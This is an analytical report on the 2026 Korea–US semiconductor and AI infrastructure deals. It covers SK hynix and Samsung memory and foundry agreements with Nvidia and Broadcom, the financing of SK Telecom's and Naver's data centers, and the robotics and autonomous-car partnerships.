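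Some customers are already adapting to the shortage by moving from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones. A batch of 2,400 DRAM dies makes 200 stacks of 12 layers or 300 stacks of 8, before any losses. Customers can therefore equip more accelerators from the same supply of dies, but each accelerator gets less memory unless each die holds more.

SK hynix expects larger dies to offset much of the capacity lost when customers move from 12-layer HBM4 to 8-layer HBM4E. If a die grew from 24 to 32 gigabits, for example, a stack's capacity would fall only from 36 to 32 gigabytes. SK hynix did not name the customers, but 董 mentions media reports that Nvidia is one of them.

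SK hynix says that customers are stretching a limited supply and that the change has not altered its forecast for HBM demand. The change could be bad news for the company if customers had instead decided they needed less memory, but that explanation fits less well with requests for twice the available volume.

But lower stacks move some of the strain from DRAM production to packaging. In the example above, SK hynix would need 50 percent more base dies and have to assemble and test 50 percent more stacks. It says its production plans already allow for this. Its next large packaging plant, P&T7 in Cheongju, will not be complete until the end of 2027, and another in Indiana should follow in the second half of 2028. Three local residents have sued to overturn the Indiana site's rezoning, and a trial is due in December 2026.

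SK hynix can probably supply Nvidia on a very large scale if it puts Nvidia first. Unless demand weakens, it cannot also give Microsoft, Broadcom, Anthropic and OpenAI everything they want before about 2030. SK hynix warns in its prospectus that dividing a limited supply could damage its relations with customers and bring more political and legal scrutiny.

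## Samsung's chip supply and manufacturing agreement with Broadcom

The chip manufacturing portion of Samsung's MOU with Broadcom is a bigger change for Samsung than the memory supply portion, because Samsung can already sell all the HBM it makes, while its foundry has struggled for years to win enough orders.

### What Broadcom needs from a supplier

Large cloud companies run many similar AI calculations. A chip built only for those calculations, called an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), can do them more cheaply and with less electricity than a general-purpose GPU. The cloud company decides what the chip has to do. Broadcom does much of the detailed design, supplies ready-made circuits for jobs such as moving data on and off the chip, and arranges production. It also sells networking chips, which pass data between the AI processors in a data center.

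Google and Meta are both Broadcom customers, and in April Broadcom extended its partnership with Meta through 2029, according to The Next Web. Broadcom therefore has to plan years ahead. Each accelerator needs a processor, several stacks of HBM and a package to join them, so a shortage of any one leaves the others unused.

Samsung markets its combined offer as a "one-stop turnkey" service, as 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력*. Its engineers could fit the processor, memory and package to one another from the start, which should shorten development. But every foundry has its own design rules, so Broadcom would need months of redesign to move a processor designed for Samsung to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Google or Meta would presumably have to accept the risk of that delay too.

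### HBM4 and HBM4E

Samsung announced that it would supply memory, including HBM, for Broadcom's next accelerators, but did not name a generation. The Next Web reports that the deal covers HBM4 and HBM4E. That fits Samsung's schedule, since HBM4 already made up 60 percent of the company's HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Samsung plans to start mass-producing HBM4E in the first half of 2027.

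Samsung's HBM4 sends up to 13 gigabits a second over each of a stack's 2,048 data lines, or about 3.3 terabytes a second in total. Samsung's own foundry makes the base die, which manages this traffic, on its 4-nanometer process. So every stack Samsung sells for a Broadcom accelerator would give the foundry some work, even if Broadcom never ordered a processor there.

It is unclear when the extra memory would arrive. By late October Samsung had sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027, and customers were asking for more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Broadcom may already have a share of the 2027 output, perhaps under one of Samsung's long-term contracts with unnamed customers. Otherwise it will probably have to wait until 2028 for large quantities.

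### Manufacture at 2 nanometers and below

A foundry uses light to project the patterns of a chip design onto a silicon wafer, then etches or fills the marked areas. It repeats this layer by layer until the wafer carries billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. In Samsung's 2-nanometer process, the part that turns each transistor on and off surrounds the channel that carries the current, which reduces leakage so the chip wastes less power. "Below" 2 nanometers could include Samsung's planned 1.4-nanometer process, for which Samsung has agreed to develop test chips with some customers.

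For this manufacturing, Samsung named only Broadcom's "Wireless Broadband Communications" chips. The name suggests chips for equipment such as Wi-Fi routers and phones. These chips are much smaller and cheaper than AI accelerators. 박 reports that the 2-nanometer work would also cover AI chips, but Samsung mentioned AI and networking chips only in connection with packaging that it expects to add later. Making accelerators may therefore be a hope for a second stage.

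Starting with small chips would make sense, because Samsung has had trouble with its 2-nanometer yield. If a wafer had an average of one fatal defect per 5 square centimeters, scattered at random, about 82 percent of 1-square-centimeter chips, roughly the size of a phone processor, would have no fatal defects. The share would fall to about 20 percent for 8-square-centimeter accelerators. Designers can make some of the damaged chips usable by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty areas, but the cost per working chip still rises steeply with size.

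Samsung began mass-producing 2-nanometer chips in 2025. The best-known is the Exynos 2600, its own phone processor. Success with that chip would not show that Samsung can make accelerators at a reasonable price.

### 2.3D and 2.5D packaging

HBM's 2,048 data lines are too many and too fine for an ordinary circuit board. In 2.5D packaging, the manufacturer instead places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring, and mounts the interposer on the package base. It is called 2.5D because the memory dies are stacked but the processor sits beside them.

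2.3D packaging usually replaces the silicon interposer with an organic one, made of material similar to that in a circuit board. Organic interposers are cheaper and easier to make in large sizes, but their wiring is generally coarser. Broadcom could use 2.3D for chips that need fewer connections and keep 2.5D for the most demanding accelerators.

Packaging is the least settled part of the agreement. Samsung wrote only that the companies expect to extend their work to packaging, and that this would build on the 2-nanometer process. If Broadcom keeps making its accelerators at TSMC, Samsung may not package them either.

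### How much of the $200 billion is manufacturing?

The companies estimate that the collaboration will be worth more than $200 billion through 2030. They did not publish quantities, prices, or how that total is split between memory and foundry.

Some reports made the $200 billion look like a foundry order. Hooyeon Kim (2026), in the Bloomberg story *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom*, described a contract to make chips for Broadcom, with a focus on 2-nanometer chips. 조 (2026), in *삼성전자, 美브로드컴과 '5년간 2천억불 규모' 메모리·파운드리 협력*, more accurately reported that the companies had begun talks toward memory and foundry contracts.

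The table shows three possible splits, counting packaging as foundry work. It compares them with Samsung's current foundry revenue, about $13 billion a year at the second-quarter 2026 rate, and with Gartner's forecast of $86 billion for the entire 2027 HBM market.

| Foundry's part of the $200 billion | Foundry work per year | Compared with Samsung's foundry revenue | Memory per year | Compared with the HBM market |
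|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | $4 billion | 31% | $36 billion | 42% |
| One quarter | $10 billion | 77% | $30 billion | 35% |
| One half | $20 billion | 153% | $20 billion | 23% |

Even one quarter looks high, because Samsung was still discussing projects with Broadcom at the end of July, and an advanced chip usually takes about two years or more to go from early design to mass production. If Broadcom's chips went into mass production at the start of 2028, Samsung would have three years to earn $50 billion from them, or almost $17 billion a year, which is more than its entire foundry business earns now.

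But if nearly all of the money is for memory, Broadcom's $36 billion a year and the roughly $80 billion estimated above for Nvidia's purchases from SK hynix would come to $116 billion, well over Gartner's figure for all HBM makers and customers. As with the Nvidia deal, prices and timing could explain some of the difference. Samsung did not specify who would pay, so it may also have counted HBM that Google or Meta would buy for chips designed by Broadcom.

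Even a small foundry share would matter to Samsung. A tenth of the $200 billion total would be $20 billion, more than the $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla that Samsung won in 2025 (Yang, 2026, *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push*).

### Samsung's foundry beside TSMC

TSMC took in about $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and held 72.5 percent of the foundry market, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung came second with $3.26 billion and 5.9 percent, just ahead of the Chinese foundry SMIC. TSMC takes in about as much in one quarter as the Broadcom agreement, including memory chips, would bring Samsung in a year.

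Samsung's share of the foundry market fell from 9 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 7 percent in the fourth, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. Its foundry revenue grew 1.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but its competitors grew faster.

The foundry has also lost billions of dollars a year since 2022, according to Farooqui (2026) in *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years*. In June, observers expected a profit by the third quarter. At the end of July, Samsung said only that a profit was possible in the near future, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "파운드리 흑자전환 가까운 시일 내 가능*. Analysts at Korean brokerages think the foundry still lost money in the third quarter, but this is an estimate because Samsung does not publish separate results for the foundry.

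A foundry must pay for its buildings and machines whether or not it has orders, and Yang writes that Broadcom's commitments could put more of Samsung's advanced capacity to use. This applies to future plants, since Samsung said in July that its lines for 8 nanometers and below were already running at their maximum. The foundry as a whole apparently kept losing money even so, which suggests that more orders alone may not make it profitable. Samsung expects the recovery to come from better yields and higher prices as well as fuller plants.

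### Pyeongtaek and Taylor

Samsung did not announce where it would make Broadcom's chips. The Next Web names Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, where Samsung has its most advanced manufacturing complex. The choice matters because Samsung expects to run short of capacity. *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동* (권, 2026) reports that the company expects demand for chips at 8 nanometers and below to exceed what it can make in 2027, and that it plans to expand its 8-, 4- and 2-nanometer lines.

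Much of the new capacity will come from Taylor, Texas. By late October Samsung had started up the cleanroom of its first plant there and was moving in equipment, with production due to begin in 2027. A 2-nanometer chip for an unnamed large customer should enter mass production in the second half of that year. The customer may well be Tesla, because TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet The Bell, reported in 2025 that Samsung would make two generations of Tesla's AI chips at Taylor. If so, Broadcom would have to wait for later lines there or rely on Pyeongtaek.

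It is less certain that Samsung will build a second plant at Taylor soon. *엔비디아·브로드컴 손잡고 美테일러 증설···삼성 파운드리 반격* (고, 2026) reported on October 26 that construction was getting under way. Three days later, Samsung told investors that it was still reviewing additional plants, without giving a location or schedule. Samsung's account deserves more weight, although a company may prepare a site before formally deciding to build.

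### The earlier agreement with AMD

Samsung had already signed an MOU with AMD on March 18, 2026, that covered both memory and manufacturing. That MOU is separate from the one AMD signed with the Korean science ministry in July.

| | AMD, March 2026 | Broadcom, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | HBM4 for the MI455X accelerator | HBM for next-generation accelerators |
| Other memory | DDR5 for server processors | Not specified |
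| Foundry | Talks about a possible partnership | 2 nanometers and below, including wireless chips |
| Packaging | No specific plan | 2.3D and 2.5D expected to follow |
| Value | None | More than $200 billion, estimated |

The AMD agreement has more specific memory terms than the Broadcom agreement. AMD (2026) named the accelerator and the processors that would use Samsung's memory, and Samsung had also been its main supplier for the previous generation of accelerators. Broadcom went further on manufacturing by naming a process and a type of chip, while AMD agreed only to discuss having Samsung make future products.

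In both agreements, Samsung seems to be using scarce memory to attract foundry customers. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Samsung ink memory supply memorandum for EPYC and Instinct products* describes the AMD agreement as an exchange in which AMD would secure memory for the life of its products and Samsung would get a chance to manufacture for a major chip designer. TSMC cannot match this offer because it does not sell HBM. But if memory became plentiful before a customer had designed a chip for Samsung's process, the customer would have less reason to go ahead.

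AMD and Broadcom may also want a second foundry because TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometer lines were fully booked in the second quarter. That reason could outlast the memory shortage, but Samsung would benefit only if its yields were good enough.

### Orders since July

Five days after announcing the MOU, Samsung was still in talks with Broadcom and other major customers on multiple projects, according to Kang Suk-chae, an executive vice president of its foundry business (Chen, 2026, *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks*). Kang expected Samsung to win more than twice as many 2-nanometer projects in 2026 as in 2025.

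Samsung repeated this forecast in October. The forecast is encouraging for the foundry but gives little indication of how much money is involved, since a project can be anything from a small specialized chip to millions of phone processors. Samsung did not publish the number of projects or their value.

Neither company appears to have announced a Broadcom order since. *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026) reports that some of the 2-nanometer orders Samsung won in the third quarter came from large cloud companies. Samsung did not name the cloud companies, and Broadcom could have designed one of the chips. *Samsung secures Faraday 2nm ASIC order, broadening AI and HPC footprint* (Chen, 2026) reports another order from Faraday, a Taiwanese company that designs custom chips for others. Until then, Samsung's 2-nanometer business had consisted mostly of chips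 for mobile devices, so the order at least suggests that designers of data center chips are willing to try the process.

Amazon and Google are reportedly also considering Samsung because TSMC has too little 2-nanometer capacity. *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee Gwang-young, 2026) describes Samsung's yield as the deciding factor. If Google chose Samsung to make an accelerator that Broadcom designs, this could become the first large foundry order to follow from the MOU. Google could also have Samsung make a chip designed without Broadcom, which would give the foundry a major customer but leave the agreement with Broadcom unfulfilled.

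## Data centers planned in South Korea

The companies at the summit planned about 5 GW of data centers in South Korea. At full power, these would use about as much electricity as four large nuclear reactors produce. Kim said they would hold roughly 2 million GPUs. Some of the memory that SK hynix sells to Nvidia would therefore return to Korea inside finished AI systems.

### How the projects add up to 5 GW

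SK Telecom is a partner in three of the four projects behind the 5 GW, and Naver leads the fourth.

| Project | Size | Intended users | Hardware | First opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom and Nvidia | Up to 2 GW | Businesses in Korea and elsewhere in Asia | Vera Rubin | 2027 |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic | About 1 GW | Anthropic | Left to later talks | Left to later talks |
| SK Telecom and Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 100 MW at Ulsan; gigawatt scale in the long term | Probably AWS and its cloud customers | Not specified in July | Second half of 2027 |
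| Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield | 200 MW at Sejong by 2028; 1 GW later | AI companies, other businesses and government | Vera Rubin and the previous generation, Blackwell | First half of 2027 |

The sizes add up to 5 GW only if AWS and Naver count as 1 GW each, which is presumably how Kim reached his total. But Naver has a schedule only for its first 200 MW. Counting only those 200 MW for Naver would reduce the total to 4.2 GW.

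Naver's other 800 MW may be outside Korea. The Korea Times (2026) reported in June that a gigawatt is nearly four times the maximum capacity of Naver's Sejong data center. Naver intends to expand abroad in stages, with Sejong as its main base, according to *네이버, 브룩필드와 12조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯엔비디아도 곧 3대 주주로* (정, 2026).

SK Telecom's projects may also overlap. TelecomTV's *SK Group forges big tech AI alliances* quotes SK Group as saying that Anthropic would take part in a construction project SK Telecom was already pursuing. That could be the project in Ulsan, where SK Telecom is building with AWS. If Anthropic took its gigawatt there, Kim's total would include the same capacity twice, and the four projects would come to 3.2 GW.

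Little of this capacity was new. On July 5, almost three weeks before the summit, SK Telecom announced that it would build up to 15 GW in Korea and open the first 5 GW in stages from 2029. Naver had announced its 1 GW goal in June. SK Telecom's first 5 GW and Naver's 1 GW add up to 6 GW, more than Kim's total, so the summit mainly added American partners to data centers that Korean companies already wanted to build.

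Most of the 5 GW is also years away. The only parts with opening dates before 2029 are Naver's 200 MW, the first 100 MW at Ulsan, and SK Telecom's first AI factory with Nvidia. The first two make up 6 percent of the 5 GW, and the companies did not give the size of the third.

### Checking the number of GPUs

Kim's figures imply 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, compared with 2 kilowatts in Nvidia's figures for Sejong. At 2 kilowatts each, 5 GW could power 2.5 million GPUs, half a million more than Kim announced.

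Rounding alone could explain the difference. If "about 5 GW" meant 4.5 GW and "roughly 2 million" meant 2.25 million, Kim's ratio would also be 2 kilowatts. Nvidia may also have counted only the power for computing equipment, while Kim included cooling and electrical losses. An extra 25 percent for these would turn 2 kilowatts into 2.5. Sejong will also have some Blackwell GPUs, which generally draw less power than the newer GPUs in Vera Rubin.

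Kim's figure of 2 million is a rough measure of size, not an order for that many Nvidia chips. AWS designs its own accelerators, and Anthropic and SK Telecom have not yet decided what hardware they will use.

### Ulsan, with Amazon Web Services

SK Telecom's most advanced site is in Ulsan, an industrial port city in the southeast. SK Group and AWS announced the project in June 2025. AWS already ran a data center in Seoul and had begun building a second one in Korea, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea’s largest AI data center*.

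The project started as a 100 MW facility and should begin operating in the second half of 2027. SK puts the cost at about 7 trillion won, or $5.2 billion (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). If that covers the first 100 MW, it matches SK Telecom's general estimate of about 70 trillion won per gigawatt.

SK Telecom had already said in November 2025 that it would expand its Ulsan data center to 1 GW (SK Telecom, 2025). The July agreement with AWS could add more sites around the country. SK Telecom would contribute its experience of building and running Korean data centers, and AWS would contribute its cloud technology and customers.

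Chey told reporters in September that "Ulsan has almost come all the way to 900 megawatts". He was referring to the planned expansion; SK had built far less than 900 MW. SK was still discussing the expansion with global technology companies, and Chey hoped to announce it soon.

President Lee toured the site on November 21, while it was under construction. He said he expected progress there to bring "additional investments from global AI companies", according to The Korea Times' *Lee visits AI data center construction site in Ulsan* (2026). This suggests SK had not yet secured the customers for the larger site, though it may have been close to agreements with some.

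### SK Telecom's 2 GW with Nvidia

SK Telecom and Nvidia have announced three successively larger plans. In October 2025, Nvidia (2025) said that SK Group was building an AI factory with more than 50,000 GPUs and would complete the first phase by late 2027. This was SK's part of Nvidia's wider GPU commitments to Korea. SK hynix would use some of the GPUs to design chips and simulate its factories, and SK would rent some to outside organizations. At 2 to 2.5 kW each, 50,000 GPUs would need 100 to 125 MW.

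In June 2026, SK Telecom said it would build a gigawatt-scale "AI Cloud", a group of data centers that rent out GPUs for AI work. Nvidia (2026) expected the first to open in 2027. The main customers would be Korean companies, including robot makers and other industrial firms. SK Telecom hoped to expand to the rest of Asia later.

The July agreement raised the size to as much as 2 GW, enough for 800,000 to 1 million GPUs at the same power per GPU. It also came with priority access to Vera Rubin systems, which could be valuable if Nvidia's chips stay scarce. The opening date remained 2027.

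SK Telecom will follow DSX, Nvidia's blueprint for an AI factory, which covers the processors, the software and the building. A ready-made design should save SK Telecom time but would make it harder to switch to another chip supplier later.

The 2027 date leaves little time to construct a new building, so SK Telecom will probably have to put the first AI factory in one already under way, perhaps at Ulsan. The factory may open with only a small part of the 2 GW.

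It is much less clear who will pay. SK Telecom expects to combine its own money with investment from partners, long-term customer contracts and project financing (loans repaid from a project's future income). It has set up a subsidiary, SK Hyper, to find sites and customers and to build substations and power lines. The board approved 750 billion won for SK Hyper through 2030, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom establishes AI data centre unit for planned 15 GW build-out*.

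SK Hyper's chief executive, Chung Suk-geun, puts the cost of SK Telecom's first 5 GW at $350 billion including equipment, according to EconoTimes' *SK Hyper Seeks Outside Funding for Five-Gigawatt Data Center Phase* (2026). The 750 billion won, or about $560 million, would cover less than 0.2% of that. SK Hyper plans to raise money over three to four years and share the construction costs with tenants and outside investors. As of October, it aimed to complete its first outside financing round by late 2026 or early 2027.

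Chung's estimate comes to $70 billion per gigawatt. SK Telecom's July estimate of 70 trillion won was worth about $52 billion in October, at roughly 1,340 won to the dollar. If the two estimates cover the same things, the cost rose by about a third in under four months. In July, SK Telecom attributed part of the cost to memory prices. If higher memory prices also explain the increase, SK hynix profits from the price rise that makes its sister company's data centers more expensive.

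At Chung's price, the 2 GW of data centers planned with Nvidia would cost $140 billion, compared with the $100 billion estimated earlier from Naver's project. If Nvidia and SK had used a price that high in July, memory would account for about $360 billion of their $500 billion partnership instead of $400 billion.

### Anthropic's gigawatt and the question of permits

SK Telecom has been an investor in Anthropic since 2023, as Kim Hyun-ah (2026) notes in *SK Forms 'AI Alliance' with NVIDIA, Microsoft, and Anthropic*. The memorandum the two companies signed in July left the details of the data center to later talks. Anthropic would mainly use the center's computing power, but it might also invest in the center.

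Anthropic could make the project much easier to finance even without investing in it. If it signed a ten-year lease, for example, SK Telecom could show lenders before construction started that the project would have a steady income. Lenders have no such assurance from the memorandum alone.

After Amodei met Lee, Kim said Anthropic might go from 1 gigawatt to "2 or even 3 gigawatts". When Amodei asked for quick regulatory approvals, Lee replied, "Speed is one thing I'm known for," according to The Korea Herald. Lee did not name a permit or a deadline. The account comes from Kim, who was presenting the trip as a success, so the larger sizes are best treated as a possibility the two sides discussed.

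Amodei had good reason to ask about permits. An AI company that rents a gigawatt of capacity needs it within a few years, and slow approvals could cancel out Korea's advantage in building quickly. The Ulsan site would probably be Anthropic's fastest option because construction there has already begun.

### How Naver is financing Sejong

Naver's project was the furthest along financially by December. Naver runs the data center, Gak Sejong, and will start with 55 MW of AI capacity in the first half of 2027. It plans to reach 100 MW by the end of that year and 200 MW in 2028.

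When Naver announced 55 MW in June, its plan already included 100 MW later in 2027 and 200 MW in 2028, the Miami Herald reported. In July, Nvidia presented the 200 MW as "more than tripling" the 55 MW. Only the funding was new: $1 billion from Nvidia and up to $9 billion from Brookfield, with Naver paying any remaining costs.

By August, Naver was considering an "asset-light" structure in which a company led by Brookfield would own the GPUs and a Naver subsidiary would sell the computing power, according to *Naver taps Brookfield for up to US$9 billion in data center financing* (Wang, 2026).

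Finding lenders in Korea was difficult. *Big AI ambitions, cautious lenders* (Choi, 2026) reports that Korean financial firms doubted that there was enough demand for AI data centers. Besides the building, power and cooling that make up most of an ordinary data center, an AI data center needs expensive GPUs, so lenders have to judge how much of the time customers will use them and at what price.

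On October 27, Naver and Brookfield signed a contract that largely follows the August plan. 김 (2026), in *네이버 브룩필드와 90억 달러 'AI 팩토리' 인프라 정식 계약*, describes how it works:

1. Brookfield sets up a company, provisionally called Asset Co., and owns all its shares.
2. Asset Co. spends up to $9 billion on GPUs and data center facilities.
3. Naver Cloud, a Naver subsidiary, rents the computing power from Asset Co. and sells it to customers.
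4. Naver Cloud pays Asset Co. fees linked to its revenue from the business.
5. Naver guarantees those fees for up to eight years, until the end of 2034.

The guarantee covers up to 18.74 trillion won (about $14 billion), equal to 65 percent of Naver's equity. Naver says it is a way to build trust and involves no actual spending, but Naver will have to pay if Naver Cloud can't.

The guarantee probably addresses the doubts Choi describes, because it moves much of the risk of weak demand from Brookfield to Naver. It is unclear how the guarantee fits with revenue-based fees. Brookfield may have negotiated a minimum fee, since the guarantee would be worth little if the fees could fall to almost nothing.

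Spread over eight years, the full amount would come to 2.3 trillion won a year. Naver's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 451 billion won, or 1.8 trillion at an annual rate. If the AI business failed completely, it could therefore wipe out the profit from Naver's search engine, shopping and other services.

Although the structure is described as "asset-light", Naver will normally have to include Asset Co.'s GPUs and debts in its consolidated accounts. Brookfield owns all of Asset Co.'s shares, but Naver has enough control over the company to count it as a subsidiary.

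### The first customer

In November, Naver signed its first customer, a US company that specializes in inference (running trained AI models to answer users' requests). The contract is worth 2 trillion won, about $1.5 billion, for 20 MW of computing power, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Naver clinches $1.5 bil. AI computing deal with US firm*. At 2 kilowatts each, 20 MW is enough for about 10,000 GPUs.

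If Naver sold all 200 MW at the same price, it would take in 20 trillion won, slightly more than the amount it has guaranteed. Whether that would cover its costs depends on the length of the contracts. Over five years, revenue would be 4 trillion won a year, well above the guaranteed fees, which average 2.3 trillion a year. Over eight years, revenue would be only 2.5 trillion a year, which would leave little for electricity and staff.

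Naver also said that its contracted data center capacity already exceeds 200 MW. This apparently refers to space it has secured for its GPUs rather than computing power it has sold, because the 20 MW contract was its first and it was still negotiating with more than ten other companies. The 20 MW contract covers over a third of the capacity due to open in early 2027, but only a tenth of that planned for 2028.

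Brookfield has said it will continue the partnership in later phases, as Nam (2026) reports in *Naver chairman meets Brookfield CEO, discusses AI data center business*. At the first phase's cost per megawatt, the other 800 MW would require about $40 billion. Naver could hardly guarantee that in the same way, because its guarantee for the $9 billion first phase already equals almost two thirds of its equity.

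### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia is investing in Naver, whose data center will use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would pay $1 billion for new shares, which would give it about 4.5 percent of Naver and make it the third-largest shareholder. The October contract with Brookfield met Nvidia's main condition, and payment was scheduled for October 30. Asset Co. will use Brookfield's money to buy GPUs from Nvidia.

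If half of the $10 billion went to Nvidia's hardware, Nvidia would invest $1 billion, receive $5 billion in sales, and still own the shares. The investment also helps Naver raise money from others, who may take it as a sign that Nvidia believes in the project.

People worry about such circular deals because they can make demand look stronger than it is. If a chipmaker funds its customers, some of its sales depend on its own money and might disappear when it stops investing. In a downturn, Nvidia's orders would also fall along with the value of its shares in its customers.

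This concern is fairly weak for Sejong. Nvidia provides only a tenth of the planned money, and it refused to invest until Naver had at least $9 billion from elsewhere. But Brookfield's money is not completely separate from Nvidia. Asset Co. belongs to Brookfield's AI infrastructure fund, according to Telecompaper's *Naver seals USD 9 bln Brookfield deal for AI factory expansion*, and Nvidia is a founding partner in Brookfield's AI infrastructure program. If Nvidia put money into that fund, its real share of the project would be higher than a tenth.

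The circular element could become much larger at SK Telecom. Nam and Lee write that SK Telecom will "pursue investment cooperation" as part of its Nvidia agreement, without giving an amount. If Nvidia paid for a tenth of the 2 GW, the same share as at Sejong, it would invest $10 billion to $14 billion, on top of what it pays SK hynix for memory.

The most important question is whether outside customers will pay enough for the computing power. If they do, it makes little difference that Nvidia helped finance the chips. Otherwise, the investments only postpone the problem. At a forum in Ulsan in September, Chey similarly warned that the AI industry might make huge investments for little return and said it needed better business models.

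### Electricity, workers and time

SK Telecom promotes Korea as a good place for data centers partly because of its steady electricity from nuclear power and natural gas. But to receive that electricity, a gigawatt site needs a connection to the high-voltage grid and its own substation to lower the voltage to a level the buildings can use.

SK Telecom has started to secure the equipment for this. In November, it signed an agreement with Hyosung Heavy Industries, a Korean maker of power equipment, that includes a stable supply of key parts for 345-kilovolt substations, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom and Hyosung Heavy Industries partner on GW-scale AI data centres*. The agreement should reduce the risk of transformer delays, but SK Telecom would still need permission to connect each site and enough capacity on the lines to it.

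The two companies will also test a system that distributes direct current at 800 volts, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea’s SK Telecom, Hyosung Plan 800-Volt Tests for AI Data Centers* (2026). The grid supplies alternating current, but chips run on direct current. Converting the electricity fewer times would waste less of it, and a higher voltage allows thinner cables for the same power. On a 1 GW site, saving 2 percent would free 20 MW, as much as Naver sold to its first customer.

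SK Telecom intends to coordinate its choice of sites with the government's plans for regional development and power supply. Its July plan includes more than 2 GW in the southeast, around Ulsan, and another 1 GW in the southwest, where it is also working with OpenAI on a data center. This leaves almost 2 GW of its first 5 GW without a stated region. SK Telecom may still be waiting to see where it can get electricity and customers.

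Construction workers are scarce too. During his visit to Ulsan, Lee said the government would help relieve the shortage. SK hynix and Samsung are building chip plants at the same time and probably need many of the same electricians and pipefitters, so faster work on the data centers could slow the memory production that the July chip deals depend on.

Delays are especially expensive for an AI data center because GPUs lose value quickly as Nvidia releases better ones. Digital Today lists depreciation, the cost of replacing equipment, and finding enough customers to keep the machines busy among SK Telecom's main difficulties. SK Telecom can limit its losses by ordering GPUs only when a building has power. Naver has less freedom, because it has promised to open its first 55 MW by mid-2027 and has guaranteed fees until 2034, when customers may no longer pay much for the GPUs it installs now.

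## Agreements on robots, cars, business software, research and start-up investment

The remaining agreements involve far less money than those on chips and data centers, and most have no stated value. Some continue work that began before July. Hyundai was already preparing cars for Waymo, and many Samsung employees were using Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

| Partners | Under way before the summit | Added in July | Apparent result by early December 2026 |
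|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Motor Group, Nvidia | GPU supply, self-driving work, plan for an application center | Shared robot platform | No platform or opening date |
| Hyundai, Waymo | Ioniq 5 partnership | No new quantity or date | First cars delivered |
| Samsung SDS, Anthropic | Claude for Samsung employees | Joint sales, engineer training | No outside customer named |
| KAIST, Nvidia | Not known | Joint laboratory, physical AI center | Laboratory planning a data release for 2027 |
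| Seoul National University, Nvidia | Not known | Plan for a research center | No opening date |
| National Pension Service, six US venture capital firms | Pension fund's San Francisco office | Six MOUs | No investment announced |

### A shared platform for robots

To test a new idea for controlling a robot, a university team first needs a robot whose motors, sensors, computer and software work together. Another team with a different robot may have to rewrite much of the software before it can test the same idea.

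Hyundai and Nvidia want to reduce this work with their Robot Reference Platform. Hyundai Motor Group says the platform will provide universities, research institutes and start-ups with research robots that have a standard set of hardware and software. A start-up could then, for example, teach a robot to grip objects without first building an arm.

Hyundai gave no delivery date or number of robots, and it is unclear whether users would have to buy them. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support the platform even if the robots bring in little money, because researchers who learn to use its software may later choose its chips for their products.

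The plan for the Robot Application Center, which Nam and Lee say will be in Korea, probably predates the July 2026 deals. Hyundai Motor Group said in October 2025 that it would work with Nvidia and the Korean government to set up an AI application center and an AI technology center.

Hyundai opened a similarly named center in the United States, the Robot Metaplant Application Center, in June 2026. Hyundai Motor Company (2026) says the center trains factory robots, collects data from them and tests them before they reach a production line. Hyundai expected to expand it tenfold by the end of the year, but this would not fulfill the plan for a center in Korea.

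Hyundai's own robot business is further along than the shared platform. Boston Dynamics, its American robot company, already makes the four-legged Spot and the warehouse robot Stretch. Hyundai plans a US factory that could make up to 30,000 robots a year by 2028, and wants to start using the humanoid Atlas at its Georgia car plant in 2028. Boston Dynamics is developing the AI for its humanoids with Google DeepMind, so Hyundai has a robotics partner besides Nvidia.

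Hyundai also cited an earlier agreement with Nvidia for 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. In August it said a 100-megawatt data center at Saemangeum, on Korea's west coast, would begin opening in 2029 with room for more than 50,000 GPUs. Blackwell was the previous generation by 2026, so Hyundai will presumably install the Blackwell GPUs elsewhere first or put newer ones in Saemangeum.

The two companies' work on self-driving cars also predates the summit. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that Hyundai would build on DRIVE Hyperion, a package of in-car computers and software for developing autonomous vehicles. They planned to use it for driver assistance, where a person must keep watching the road, and for robotaxis run by Hyundai's subsidiary Motional. In July they repeated the plan to put DRIVE Hyperion into Hyundai's vehicles. Hyundai gave a date a month later, saying that driver assistance developed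 with Nvidia would appear in a mass-produced car in 2028.

### Hyundai as a manufacturer for Waymo

Hyundai borrowed the term "autonomous vehicle foundry" from the chip industry. It wants to build cars for companies that have a self-driving system but no car factory. The comparison is loose, because Hyundai designs the car as well as building it.

Hyundai was preparing to launch this business in August 2024 (Hazarika, 2024, *2024 CEO Investor Day*). Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, became its first customer that October.

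Hyundai assembles the electric Ioniq 5 in Georgia with backup systems for steering, braking, power and communications. A robotaxi needs these because it has no driver to take over if a part fails. The car also has powered doors, so it can close one that a passenger has left open. A plant in Arizona then installs Waymo's sensors and computers, and the car joins Waymo's taxi fleet.

Hyundai had little new to announce at the summit, although the Korea Herald reported that it "unveiled" the foundry plan there. Its July statement described the same car from the same factory as the original announcement by Waymo (2024), but gave no quantity or delivery date. In 2024, Waymo had promised road tests by late 2025 and "significant volume over multiple years".

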